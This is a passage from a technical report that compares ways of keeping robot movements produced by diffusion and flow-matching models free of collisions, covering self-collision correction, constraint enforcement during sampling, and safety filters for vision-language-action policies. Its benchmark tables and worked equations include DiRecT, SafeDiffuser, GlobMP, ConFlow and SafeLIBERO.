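| No correction | 0.193 | 96.0% | −6.42 |
| Editing the movement by gradient | 0.019 | 95.5% | −8.63 |
| Changing the noise by gradient | 0.007 | 15.4% | −7.60 |
| PhysibleMDM | 0.015 | 87.7% | −6.59 |
| PhysibleMDM without noise standardisation | 0.009 | 76.0% | −7.29 |

The overlaps look tiny because the averages include every frame and all 32 checked pairs of body parts, most of which never touch. At least 90 per cent of the uncorrected frames had no detected self-collision, so an average of 0.193 mm means that the overlaps in each remaining frame added up to at least 6 cm on average.

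The method that removed the most overlap also destroyed the style, so a low collision figure alone is a poor measure of success. Editing the movement directly preserved the style but produced about nine times as much jerk as leaving it uncorrected, which would strain a robot's motors. PhysibleMDM removed 92 per cent of the overlap with little extra jerk, but the classifier failed to recognise the style in about one window in eight, up from one in 25.

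Standardisation is responsible for much of the style that was preserved. It rescales each set of random numbers to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the noise used in training. Without it, the search can use noise unlike any the model was trained on, which gives it more freedom to avoid collisions but makes odd movements more likely.

Stölzle and colleagues also applied the method to a model of a two-legged robot with 20 joints, where the average overlap fell by 81 per cent. In a separate test, they trained simulated controllers to perform a two-footed jump, using either the original or a corrected version as the reference. The correction was mainly meant to make the movement achievable with the robot's motors and foot contacts. The controller trained on the corrected jump followed the positions of the body parts 16 per cent more closely, but its error in the position of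 the whole robot was 40 per cent larger. The test covered only one movement and doesn't isolate the effect of removing self-collisions.

Each half-second of movement took 3.8 seconds to optimise on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, even without the motor calculations, so the method suits movements prepared in advance. Because it only penalises collisions in its score, the movement it selects can still contain some.

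### Sign language on a humanoid

In sign language, the position of a hand can change the meaning, so small changes matter more than they usually do in a walk. Signs also bring the hands close to each other and to the body, where generated movements often self-intersect. In *From Sign Language Generation to Humanoid Execution*, Khan, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered storing a library of checked signs, similar to Baxter's repertoire of throws. They point out that a sign changes with the signs around it and with the sentence, so joining fixed recordings would make the signing less natural and could distort its meaning.

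A program corrects each generated movement sequence before it is transferred to the robot. The program uses VolumetricSMPL, a body model that can compute how deeply one body part penetrates another. It adjusts the sequence in 500 small steps to reduce a weighted sum of the penetration and the change from the original movement, with an optional term that discourages jerky motion.

The version without the smoothness term reduced penetration in eight of nine sequences. The mean collision score fell from 3.52 to 0.94, but the median only from 0.82 to 0.71, so a few badly colliding sequences account for most of the improvement. The full version improved only six of ten sequences, though the two sets of sequences weren't identical. VolumetricSMPL removed all collisions from just 25 per cent of poses in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so the remaining penetration here is unsurprising.

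The median change in the pose was small, equivalent to about 0.026 rad, or 1.5°, but Khan and colleagues did not measure whether signers could still understand the result. Adding a margin, or minimum gap, would make it harder to preserve the meaning, because many signs require the hands to touch each other or the face. A correction that always kept them apart would remove this contact along with the penetration. Li and colleagues mention a similar limitation in their distance measure, which doesn't show whether a hand was meant to touch the head.

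The correction took nearly nine minutes per sequence. The program then fits the digital body to the robot's proportions and calculates joint angles that reproduce the hand movements. Next, a vision-language model compares videos of the digital human and the rendered robot and suggests changes, such as moving a wrist by 10 cm. The program recalculates the joint angles after each suggestion and checks for collisions using the robot's own geometry.

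That last check is necessary because a collision-free human movement can still make the robot collide. The penetration score reaches zero as soon as two surfaces stop overlapping, so the correction leaves no clearance. Fitting the body to the robot matches joint positions but not limb thickness, so a robot with bulkier hands could collide in a pose where the human hands only touch. Khan and colleagues showed the humanoid only in rendered images and left tests on a physical robot to future work.

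## Diffusion planners with obstacle limits added during sampling

A robot's own shape is known before training, but furniture and people can appear later. Retraining a generator for every new obstacle would be slow, so several methods change only the sampling procedure. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares ten of these methods on a small task where some limits appear only at test time.

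### The pillar task

The task comes from D3IL, a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A simulated arm moves its gripper across a plane to a target line without touching any of six round pillars. Giaretta and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 96 demonstrations. Each sample is a plan of 16 steps, and each step has six numbers, two each for the gripper's current position, desired position and commanded velocity. The arm carries out four steps, and then the program samples a new plan from the gripper's new position.

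The demonstrations avoid all six pillars, so the model can learn to avoid them too. For the test, the researchers enlarged one pillar and added two flat boundaries that restrict sideways movement, changes that the training data doesn't reflect.

Without any correction, the model reached the target in 96 of 100 runs. It must have avoided all six original pillars in at least those 96, because a run ended as soon as the gripper hit one. But it stayed within the new limits in only six runs. Imitation therefore worked about as well here as it did for Baxter, but it was almost useless for enforcing limits that the demonstrations didn't contain.

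### What a half-finished plan looks like

During training, a program mixes each recorded plan x₀ with random noise ε:

x = αx₀ + σε

The network takes the noisy plan x and learns to estimate the clean plan, x̂₀(x). Sampling starts from pure noise, where α is close to 0 and σ is close to 1, and here takes 32 steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean plan, and the sampler moves to a slightly less noisy version that fits the estimate. Φ(x) denotes the result of one step, including any fresh noise it adds.

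The coordinates of a noisy plan don't correspond to places in the room. Suppose positions are scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a pillar extends from 0.3 to 0.7 along one axis. A finished waypoint (one of the positions in the plan) at 0.9 misses the pillar. Partway through sampling, with α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, the noisy version of that waypoint is 0.54 plus noise, which on average is near the middle of the pillar. Any method that applies the obstacle limit to half-finished plans has to account for this.

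### Guidance with a collision cost

Guidance adds a push down the slope of a cost C, which grows as the plan goes further past a limit:

x ← Φ(x) − λ∇C(x̂₀(x))

The cost here depends on the predicted finished plan, so the program has to differentiate through the network to find how a change in the noisy plan x would change the cost. A version that takes less computation uses ∇C(x), the gradient of the cost at the noisy plan itself. In the example above, that version would push a good waypoint because its noisy copy lies inside the pillar.

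Either version needs only a differentiable cost and, as explained earlier, guarantees nothing.

### Projection onto the allowed set

Projection replaces each new sample with the nearest member of S, the set of plans that satisfy every limit:

x ← P(Φ(x)), where P(y) is the point of S closest to y

If a waypoint y is inside a single round pillar with centre c and radius r, it moves to c + r(y − c)/‖y − c‖. For example, if the pillar has a radius of 8 cm and the waypoint is 5 cm from its centre, the waypoint moves 3 cm straight outwards. With several limits, there is usually no such formula, so a numerical optimiser has to search for the answer.

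If the last operation is a projection and the optimiser succeeds, every waypoint of the finished plan is within the limits. But the space around a pillar is not convex, because a straight line between two allowed positions can pass through a forbidden one. The optimiser may therefore stop at a poor solution or find none.

Projection also disturbs sampling if it starts too early. In the example, it would move the noisy waypoint from 0.54 to 0.7 to avoid a collision that the finished plan would not have had. The network then receives a sample unlike the noisy plans it was trained on, and its next estimate may be worse.

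### A barrier condition on the sampling steps

The control barrier function in the previous section limited how fast an arm could approach an obstacle. SafeDiffuser, one of the methods in the comparison, applies the same idea to sampling, where the thing that moves is a half-finished waypoint. The network proposes a velocity v for the waypoint, and the program replaces it with the closest velocity u that satisfies a safety condition. In the version that Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, set out, the condition is

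∇b(x) · u + ε sgn(b(x)) |b(x)|^ρ ≥ 0

Here b is positive outside the pillar and negative inside it, ε is now a positive constant rather than noise, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Outside the pillar, the condition limits how fast the waypoint can approach. Inside, it forces the waypoint outwards at a minimum speed, so the waypoint reaches the edge in finite time. The proof assumes that sampling is a continuous motion, so a program that takes a few large steps satisfies the condition only approximately.

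A waypoint can get stuck on the edge of the pillar if its velocity v points straight at the centre. The condition forbids any inward movement, so the closest permitted velocity is zero, and the waypoint stays put while its neighbours move on. Yang and colleagues call this a local trap, which they define as a gap between consecutive waypoints that exceeds a chosen threshold. Even if every waypoint is outside the pillar, the robot may hit the pillar while crossing the gap.

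SafeFlowMatcher tries to avoid traps by generating first and correcting afterwards. A flow-matching model produces a whole plan without any limits, usually in a single step. A second phase then refines the plan, with the network's influence fading towards zero while a barrier condition moves each waypoint at least a margin δ outside the limit. The condition is relaxed at first and becomes strict at time t_w, on a scale where sampling ends at 1. A waypoint with barrier value b at that moment reaches the margin no later than

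t_w + (δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ))

For a waypoint almost at the centre of a pillar of radius 8 cm (b = −0.08 m), with a 1 cm margin, ρ = 0.5 and t_w = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 + 0.6/ε. An ε of at least 1.2 therefore gets the waypoint out before sampling ends. Engineers can choose the settings in advance for the worst violation they expect, which guidance doesn't allow.

The guarantee applies to each waypoint separately and doesn't cover whether the robot can get from one to the next. UniConFlow, mentioned at the start of the report, also handles equations that link the steps of a plan, such as those requiring each state to follow from the previous one under the robot's dynamics.

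### Correcting the predicted plan

DiRecT, the method that Giaretta and colleagues propose, never applies the limits to a noisy plan. Each round of sampling has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary sampling step, y = Φ(x).
2. Let the network predict the finished plan, p = x̂₀(y).
3. Find the plan p* in S that is closest to p. The optimiser can also take other costs into account, such as the length of the path.
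4. Move the noisy plan by a scaled version of the same change: x ← y + α(p* − p).

The factor α comes from the mixing formula. If the noise stays the same, changing the clean plan by some amount changes the noisy plan by α times that amount. In the example with the pillar between 0.3 and 0.7, a predicted waypoint at 0.9 needs no correction, wherever its noisy copy is. If the prediction is 0.6, the optimiser moves it to 0.7, and with α = 0.6 the noisy waypoint shifts by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The last round returns p* itself.

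Giaretta and colleagues derive these steps from the control problem of finding the smallest total push during sampling that makes the final plan valid. Solving that problem exactly would be far too slow, so they consider one step at a time and treat the network's current prediction as the final plan. Even with these approximations, the finished plan is guaranteed to lie in S if the last optimisation finds a valid solution.

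A much simpler program that generated a plan with no limits and projected it once at the end would have the same guarantee. DiRecT's advantage must come from the rounds before the final projection, which let the network rework the rest of the plan around each correction.

Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, provide some evidence that enforcing limits during sampling, rather than only at the end, helps. They tested both approaches on teams of disc-shaped robots crossing a shared floor. With 12 robots on a map called Basic, at the middle of three speed limits, 83 per cent of DiRecT's plans satisfied every limit, against 41 per cent of plans projected only at the end. On another map, Cross-Room, neither method produced a valid plan for six or more robots. The guarantee of a valid plan holds only when the optimiser succeeds,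 which it never did in those cases.

### Results with the enlarged pillar

In the pillar task, Giaretta and colleagues also fitted a linear model of how the gripper responds to commands and added it to the constraints so that the gripper could reach the planned positions. They ran each method 100 times.

| Method | Correction | Stayed within all limits | Reached the target | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
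| Diffuser | None | 6% | 96% | 0.22 s |
| Classifier guidance | Cost slope at the noisy plan | 0% | 0% | 0.63 s |
| Gradient guidance | Cost slope at the predicted plan | 88% | 98% | 6.62 s |
| Projected diffusion | Projection of the noisy plan | 77% | 97% | 1.37 s |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Penalties that tighten during sampling | 22% | 84% | 4.15 s |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | Barrier condition | 37% | 82% | 18.89 s |
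| SafeDiffuser-ReS | Barrier condition | 22% | 86% | 12.95 s |
| SafeDiffuser-TVS | Barrier condition | 30% | 85% | 13.28 s |
| DiRecT | Projection of the predicted plan | 100% | 100% | 0.69 s |

A tenth method, called primal-dual, sometimes produced plans that made the simulator report errors, so it has no score.

The two versions of guidance differ mainly in whether they measure the cost on the noisy plan or on the predicted one, yet their results differ greatly. This fits the argument that an obstacle limit means little when applied to a plan that is still noisy. A better choice of λ might have improved the weaker version somewhat, since it never reached the target, probably because its guidance was too strong.

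All three SafeDiffuser variants did worse than gradient guidance, even though only SafeDiffuser is backed by a proof. They also reached the target less often than the model with no correction. Local traps could explain part of this. The way the test was run may also have contributed, because Giaretta and colleagues had to adapt SafeDiffuser to their sampler and add the equations of motion to the small optimisation problem it solves at every step.

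DiRecT succeeded in all 100 runs, but every run started from the same position with the same limits, so the runs differed only in their random noise. Even for that one scene, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. Sampling is fast compared with the other methods, but the arm executes only four steps of each plan, so it would manage about six steps per second if it waited for every new plan.

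### Safe plans and unsafe movements

A second experiment, in which a ball had to roll through a maze, shows more clearly why a valid plan can still end in a collision. The researchers added obstacles that were not in the training data, sampled one long plan and had a simple controller follow it. They recorded whether the plan avoided the new obstacles and whether the ball did.

| Method | Plans that avoided the obstacles | Runs in which the ball did |
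|---|---|---|
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 22% |
| Primal-dual | 100% | 17% |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | 100% | 4% |
| SafeDiffuser-ReS | 100% | 52% |
| SafeDiffuser-TVS | 100% | 4% |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% |

The constraints did not include the maze walls. The model learned about them only from its training data, in which the ball never goes through a wall. A correction that moved the plan far from that data could therefore satisfy every constraint and still send the ball through a wall. Giaretta and colleagues show examples of such plans from the older methods. The ball can't follow a plan through a wall, and once it leaves the plan, it may hit an obstacle even if the plan stays clear of them all.

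The same thing can happen with a robot arm. Demonstrated motions follow many unwritten restrictions, such as keeping a cup upright or staying clear of a cable. A correction meant only to avoid the pillar may break one of them.

In a harder version of the maze, projection kept the ball clear of the obstacles in 78 per cent of runs, though only 42 per cent of its plans avoided them. Its average score for completing the task was 0.16, against 1.60 with no correction. The ball probably often got stuck against a wall and never came near the obstacles. DiRecT kept the ball clear in 94 per cent of runs and scored 1.62, but each plan took 98 seconds.

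A speed cap is much easier to add than an obstacle limit because the set of plans that obey it is convex, so projecting onto it is straightforward. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, a sampler that generated two different plans at once obeyed a speed cap in 59 per cent of samples without projection and in all of them with it, while its task score fell only from 0.907 to 0.890. DiRecT with the same diversity cost also always obeyed the cap and scored 0.924. Going round a pillar is harder because the whole plan has to pass on one side, and a small correction can leave part of it on each side.

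### Collisions between waypoints

All the methods so far check only a list of positions, so they can miss a collision between one position and the next, as can the path checks described earlier. Projection makes this worse because it moves a waypoint inside a pillar to the nearest allowed point, which is always on the pillar's edge. When two neighbouring waypoints both end up on the edge of a round pillar, the straight line between them cuts through it.

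For a pillar of radius r and waypoints a distance s apart, the line goes in to a depth of

r − √(r² − s²/4)

Even if no waypoint is inside a round pillar, the straight segment between two waypoints can cut into it. With a pillar of radius 8 cm and waypoints 6 cm apart, the cut can be up to 5.8 mm deep. With waypoints 1 cm apart, it is less than 0.2 mm. Thin obstacles are more dangerous, because a 6 cm step can go straight through the centre of a pillar of radius 3 cm with both ends on its edge. Keeping every waypoint at least √(r² + s²/4) from the centre, where r is the pillar's radius and s is the distance between waypoints, prevents straight segments from cutting into the pillar. For the 8 cm pillar and 6 cm steps, this means an extra margin of 5.4 mm.

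GlobMP, the method that Amiri and colleagues propose, removes the need for such a margin by checking the whole curve. It represents a movement as a chain of polynomials in time. The squared distance from the curve to a pillar's centre, minus the squared radius, is then also a polynomial, and the movement is clear of the pillar exactly when that polynomial never drops below zero. For the two waypoints 6 cm apart on the 8 cm pillar, it is

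g(t) = 36t² − 36t

in square centimetres, with t running from 0 to 1. Both ends give zero, so a check at the waypoints finds nothing wrong. Halfway along, g is −9.

When GlobMP finds a negative stretch, it calculates the closest polynomial that stays non-negative and adjusts the curve's control points to bring g towards it. It alternates these repairs with steps that make the movement smoother. It can also take a plan from a learned model as a reference, ρ(t), and require the curve γ(t) to stay close to it throughout:

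‖γ(t) − ρ(t)‖ ≤ r̄

This sets a numerical limit, r̄, on how far the curve can be from the learned plan. If the learned plan goes through the centre of a pillar with an 8 cm radius, the curve must be at least 8 cm away from the plan at that moment, so any smaller r̄ leaves no solution. Even a small r̄ doesn't ensure that the new movement respects the unwritten restrictions in the data, since a wall may be closer to the plan than r̄.

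Amiri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GlobMP keeps a valid movement valid at every step and, given a fine enough grid of starting curves, gets as close as desired to the best possible cost. The proof assumes that each obstacle's position and future movement are known exactly. The cost result doesn't apply to the experiments, because they use approximate repairs and hand-designed starting curves. The check of the whole curve still applies to them, within a numerical tolerance.

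Their multi-robot tests compare this approach with learned planners. GlobMP uses no training data in these tests. On Cross-Room, where DiRecT found no valid plans for six or more robots, GlobMP solved every problem with up to 15 robots at the middle speed limit. GlobMP did worse on the Corridor-Bay map, where it solved 60 per cent of problems with 18 robots. DiRecT generated 64 candidate plans for each of those problems, and at least one was valid in 90 per cent of them. Only 31 per cent of the candidates were valid, so DiRecT's lead depended on sampling many plans and checking them. On Cross-Room with 12 robots, DiRecT also kept more of the traffic pattern in its training data, scoring 0.90 against 0.78 for GlobMP, but that matters little when the robots would collide.

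A smooth, well-optimised path tends to pass very close to obstacles. In a separate simulated study, GlobMP's paths came right up to the 5 mm margin the researchers had set, while the other planners' paths stayed centimetres or more away. GlobMP's paths are free of collisions at every instant, but the margin has to cover the real robot's errors, as with Baxter's throws.

### From a gripper in a plane to a whole arm

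The pillar task constrains only the gripper's position in a plane. The plan contains no joint angles and the constraints don't cover the rest of the arm, so the task doesn't test for self-collision or for contact between the elbow and a pillar. For example, a plan for the tip of the two-link arm doesn't specify which of its two possible elbow positions the arm will use.

Amiri and colleagues used GlobMP to steer two learned policies on a humanoid with two arms and two dexterous hands. The policies output joint angles, but keep-out zones are defined by position in space. The program therefore treats the relation between joint angles and hand position as approximately linear, solves the problem, and repeats the process around the new curve. The guarantee for keep-out zones holds only to the extent that this approximation is accurate, while joint limits remain exact.

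A vision-language model chooses the zones from camera images before the movement starts. Amiri and colleagues argue that a wrong choice affects which valid curve the program returns but not whether it is valid. That holds only relative to the chosen zones. If the model misplaces a zone, a curve can satisfy every constraint and still hit the real object. Steering matched or improved the success rate on all four tasks, with nine or ten trials per condition, but this rate is based on completed tasks rather than collisions.

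A zone that keeps the hand away from an object doesn't stop a forearm from hitting the robot's trunk. A learned self-collision function like those described in the previous section could supply the missing limit. DiRecT's optimiser could use one directly, but errors in the function could let collisions through, so the finished plan would still need a geometric check. GlobMP would lose its main advantage if it used one, because a neural network's output along a curve is not a polynomial and the program could no longer verify the limit at every instant.

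## Flow-matching models trained with examples of infeasible motion

Two methods from 2026 build the limits into the training of flow-matching models, whereas DiRecT and the other methods in the previous section correct a generator that was trained without them. *ConFlow* adds recorded collisions to the training data, while Ma and colleagues use a collision checker to cut short the network's own steps during training. Both methods give the network evidence of where the forbidden region begins, which Baxter's training set lacked.

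### What valid movements leave open

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an example in which a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid where some cells are forbidden. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. After four valid paths, the 17 cells they pass through are known to be allowed, but any of the other eight could still be forbidden, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. More valid paths through the same 17 cells would not reduce that number.

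Adding invalid paths reduced it to three. Chou and colleagues obtained these paths without recording any failures. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the shortest allowed route, so any shorter route to the same goal must be forbidden. This assumption would fail for Baxter's throws because the search that collected them rewarded variety. A generator trained on such throws therefore needs invalid examples from another source.

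### A training target that pushes robots apart

*ConFlow* starts from the flow-matching loss described at the start of the report. With x₀ for the random starting path, x₁ for the recorded one and x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ for their mixture, the loss for a network v is

‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

If x₁ contains a collision, this loss teaches the network to reproduce it. The modified loss shifts the target for those paths only:

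‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀) − λM(x₁)∇C(x_t)‖²

M is 1 if the recorded path contains a collision and 0 otherwise, so somebody or some program has to label the data. C is a barrier term that depends on the smallest distance d between two robots and a safety radius r:

C = −(1/γ) log(1 + e^(−γ(d − r)))

The slope of C with respect to d is 1/(1 + e^(γ(d − r))). With the published values of γ = 10 and r = 0.3, the slope is 0.95 when the robots are at the same point, 0.5 at the safety radius and 0.05 at twice that distance. The extra term therefore pushes the robots apart when they are close and hardly affects them otherwise.

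Because the loss is squared, the best possible network returns the average target over all the training pairs that pass through x_t. That average is

v = (average of x₁ − x₀) + λp∇C(x_t)

where p is the share of those pairs whose recorded path collides. In other words, the network learns ordinary flow matching on all the data plus a built-in form of guidance, which is stronger where a collision is more likely. Sampling then needs no distance calculation. The colliding paths still count in the first term, however, and continue to attract samples, so λ has to be large enough to outweigh them.

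Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARF* that subtracting the loss on failures, which rewards the network for predicting them badly, makes training unstable, because the network can lower the total loss forever by making ever larger errors on them. Their method stops rewarding errors on harmful segments once the error there exceeds the error on useful ones. It keeps the useful segments of failed attempts as examples to imitate, since a robot that drops a mug may have approached it well.

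On a real robot hanging up a mug, this raised success from 50 to 85 per cent of 20 attempts, while adding the failures as ordinary demonstrations lowered it to 35 per cent. Zhao and colleagues counted completed tasks, not collisions, but the drop shows why failures need to be treated differently from successes.

### Smooth starting paths

*ConFlow* also changes the random starting path. Ordinary noise moves each of the path's 32 waypoints independently, which produces a jagged scribble. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and here it gives waypoints at times s and s′ a correlation of

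exp(−(s − s′)²/2ℓ²)

With ℓ set to 0.4 of the path's duration, neighbouring waypoints have a correlation of 0.997, so the curve is smooth. The program also fixes the ends of each curve at the required start and goal, so the network reshapes only the middle.

This partly solves the problem of applying obstacle limits to noisy plans. A mixture of two paths with the same ends is another path with those ends, so the distance between two half-finished paths is meaningful. It is less meaningful early in sampling, because the starting curves have a standard deviation of 0.77 at their midpoints, in a workspace two units wide.

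### Two robots changing places

In the experiment, two simulated robots swapped positions on a plane. About 30 per cent of the 10,000 training paths included a collision between the robots. Each model generated 256 paths without guidance, 256 with guidance to keep the robots apart, and 256 with guidance to avoid a round obstacle that was not in the training data. The table gives the share of paths with a collision.

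| Model and training paths | Robots collide, no guidance | Robots collide, robot guidance | Robots collide, obstacle guidance | Obstacle hit, obstacle guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConFlow*, all paths | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| *ConFlow*, valid paths only | 4.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Plain flow matching, valid paths only | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Plain flow matching, all paths | 5.5% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 5.9% |

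The full method halved the collision rate of plain flow matching without guidance, from 8 out of 256 to 4 out of 256. But two equally good models would have a more than one-in-three chance of differing by at least that much.

In the second row, M is always zero and the push never switches on, so the row tests only the smooth starting paths. The robots collided slightly more often than with plain flow matching on the same paths when there was no guidance (4.3 against 3.1 per cent), but less often with robot guidance (0.4 against 2.0 per cent). Each difference is only three or four paths. In a separate comparison, replacing the smooth starting paths with ordinary noise raised the full method's collision rate from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent. The smooth paths had a clearer effect on the errors at the start and goal, which fell from about 0.027 to 0.0006.

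The last row of the table is puzzling. A model that faithfully imitates data with 30 per cent collisions should collide about 30 per cent of the time. This one collided in only 5.5 per cent of paths without guidance, and in 27 per cent with guidance meant to keep the robots apart. *ConFlow* attributes the result to the ambiguity of mixed data, which explains neither the low first figure nor the fivefold increase. The results are promising, but I would not put much weight on any single comparison.

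Training made almost no difference for the new obstacle. Nine paths hit it with the full method, and ten hit it with plain flow matching on valid paths. The learned push covers only the limit used in training, so guidance has to steer paths around the new obstacle. The method doesn't check the finished path, so it can't guarantee that the path avoids either kind of collision.

The experiment included no robot arms, so self-collision did not arise. In principle, the method could handle it if d were the smallest distance between two links of one arm. That distance would have to be a differentiable function of the joint angles, which the learned functions described earlier could provide. *ConFlow* leaves arms to future work.

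### Contact penalties for robot arms

*GASP* (Merk, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) includes self-collision in its training loss. Its generator, a relative of the VAE rather than a flow-matching model, plans movements for an eight-jointed arm that plays table tennis. It trains without demonstrations. The program supplies a start and a goal, the network proposes a movement, and the loss penalises the worst contact at any moment, either with the arm itself or with its surroundings.

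Single generated movements still collided in 7.7 per cent of test problems. A conventional planner that ignores collisions had a rate of 20.9 per cent on the same problems, so the training evidently helped. Generating 16 movements and selecting a valid one where possible lowered the rate to 4.3 per cent. Merk and colleagues don't separate self-collision from other contact, but their results show that penalising contact doesn't eliminate it, even when the workspace never changes.

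Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, added a training penalty to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The penalty applies whenever a chosen point on the arm comes within 10 cm of the obstacle. Computing it requires the obstacle's exact geometry, but the trained policy works from images alone.

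When the researchers moved the obstacle to a substantially different place, the arm touched it or came within 2 cm of it in 30 per cent of simulated runs with the penalty, compared with 46 per cent without. A wider and stronger penalty reduced this to 13 per cent, but the hand ended within 10 cm of its target in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent under the milder penalty. The penalty helped less when the model was trained on 120 demonstrations instead of 40, reducing contacts and close approaches from 31 to 27 per cent of runs.

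All these losses improve the average sample without limiting any particular one. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, put projection itself inside the training loss:

‖P(x₀ + v) − x₁‖²

Here P is the projection, so the network learns to make predictions that are good after correction. The same projection enforces the limits during sampling. But the limits must be written as explicit formulas, and Christopher and colleagues tested the method on scientific data rather than robots.

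### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Ma and colleagues' method needs only a yes-or-no test of feasibility (a binary feasibility oracle), such as an ordinary collision checker. Nobody has to record or label collisions, because the infeasible examples are motions the network itself generated.

The safeguard starts from a configuration that passes the check and shortens any step that would leave the allowed region. For example, the elbow of the two-link arm must not bend past 168.5°. If a half-finished sample has the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 160°, and the network's next step would turn them by a further 10° and 17°, the elbow would reach 177°. The program tests points along the step until one fails, then repeatedly halves the interval around the boundary. Half the step is allowed in this case, so the program turns the joints by 5° and 8.5°.

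Training also needs to know how the shortened step would change if the network proposed a slightly different one. A yes-or-no answer has no slope, so the program estimates one from the geometry:

J = α(I − dnᵀ/(nᵀd))

Here d is the proposed step, α the fraction allowed, I the identity matrix and n the direction pointing straight out of the allowed region. To estimate n, the program tests pairs of points on opposite sides of a point near the boundary. When one point in a pair passes and the other fails, the line from the first to the second points roughly outward. The program averages many of these directions.

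In the example, n points along the elbow axis. If the demonstrated step was 8° at the shoulder and 4° at the elbow, the shortened step falls 3° short at the shoulder. The gradient calculated with J increases the shoulder part of the proposal and reduces the elbow part, so the network learns to turn along the boundary instead of pushing harder against it.

*ActSafeGuard*, an earlier method from the same group, uses the same shortening with limits written as linear inequalities, and it kept every executed step within them. On a simulated shoe-placing task with position and speed limits, success fell from 98 to 3 per cent when the researchers blocked the gradient through the shortening factor. On a cup-placing task with position limits alone, the same change reduced success only from 97 to 95 per cent. Learning with the safeguard seems to matter most when the limits depend on the robot's current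 state and link successive actions.

### Moving a bottle past an obstacle

Ma and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version on a simulated arm that had to carry one bottle past another without touching the second bottle or the table. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 150 demonstrations and ran each variant 30 times.

| Variant | Tasks completed | Safe steps | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary noise | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
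| π0.5, starting near the current pose | 0 of 30 | 94.12% | 0.076 s |
| Safeguard, gradient blocked | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| Safeguard | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.345 s |

The improvement in safety is large, but the differences between 8, 11 and 13 completed tasks could easily be chance. The safety score alone can mislead, since the policy in the second row never completed the task, yet 94 per cent of its steps were safe.

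The safeguard guarantees that every configuration in the finished plan passes the check, provided that the starting configuration passes and each update either ends at a configuration that passes or leaves the old one in place. Like the waypoint checks in the previous section, this guarantee doesn't cover the movement between the plan's 20 configurations. The search along each step doesn't cover it either, because it follows how a single configuration changes during sampling, which is not a movement the robot performs. The guarantee also assumes that the scene stays fixed, but a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers two metres in the time it takes to generate a plan.

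The checker receives the current scene, so it can enforce limits for an obstacle that was not in the training data. The simulator supplied exact positions in the experiment, but a real robot would have to measure them. Getting past a new obstacle is harder than avoiding a collision with it, because the safeguard only shortens steps and does not redirect them. A sample heading for the obstacle stops at its edge unless the network has learned a way around it. Ma and colleagues did not test unfamiliar kinds of obstacle.

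Their checker tests the arm's links and the carried bottle for collisions with the scene, but they describe no test for collisions between links. Adding one would be easy because the checker would only need to reject self-colliding poses, which requires no new labels or derivatives. The guarantee would then cover self-collision at the 20 checked configurations, but the extra geometry tests would make an already slow method slower.

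## Vision-language-action models among obstacles

Ma and colleagues built their bottle-carrying policy on π0.5. Like the model Wei and colleagues trained, π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", it returns the next few actions. Each action is usually seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. A separate controller works out the joint movements, so the VLA doesn't control where the elbow goes.

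Developers usually test VLAs by counting completed tasks. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also checked for safety violations during the tasks, using LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. π0.5 completed 96.6 per cent of its episodes, but in 22.4 per cent it broke at least one safety condition, for example by pushing an unrelated object more than 5 mm. Nearly all of those unsafe episodes counted as successes. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports that more varied collision-free training data helps but does not fully solve the problem. This fits the earlier results for policies trained only on valid movements.

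### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

Objects in the original LIBERO tasks rarely get in the arm's way, so *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds obstacles to 16 of the tasks to create the SafeLIBERO benchmark. At Level I, the obstacle stands close to the object the robot has to pick up, and at Level II it stands in the robot's path. Each task has 50 random arrangements per level, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The robot gets 300 steps to finish, or 550 for the longer tasks, at 20 steps per second, and a collision doesn't end the episode.

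*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that the released code records a collision when the obstacle's shifts along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm. This excludes touches that leave the obstacle in place but includes knocks from other objects.

### How AEGIS changes an action

Hu and colleagues also built AEGIS, a safety filter that sits between the VLA and the robot's controller and requires no retraining. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and outputs a label, such as "red milk carton", for the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and the program uses depth measurements from two cameras to convert the object's pixels into points in space. It discards the 20% of points farthest from their centre, keeps the largest remaining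 cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Another ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper.

The barrier function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids. To calculate it, the program places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. It keeps adjusting the plane's angle to make this distance as large as possible. The filter then requires

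dh/dt ≥ −10h

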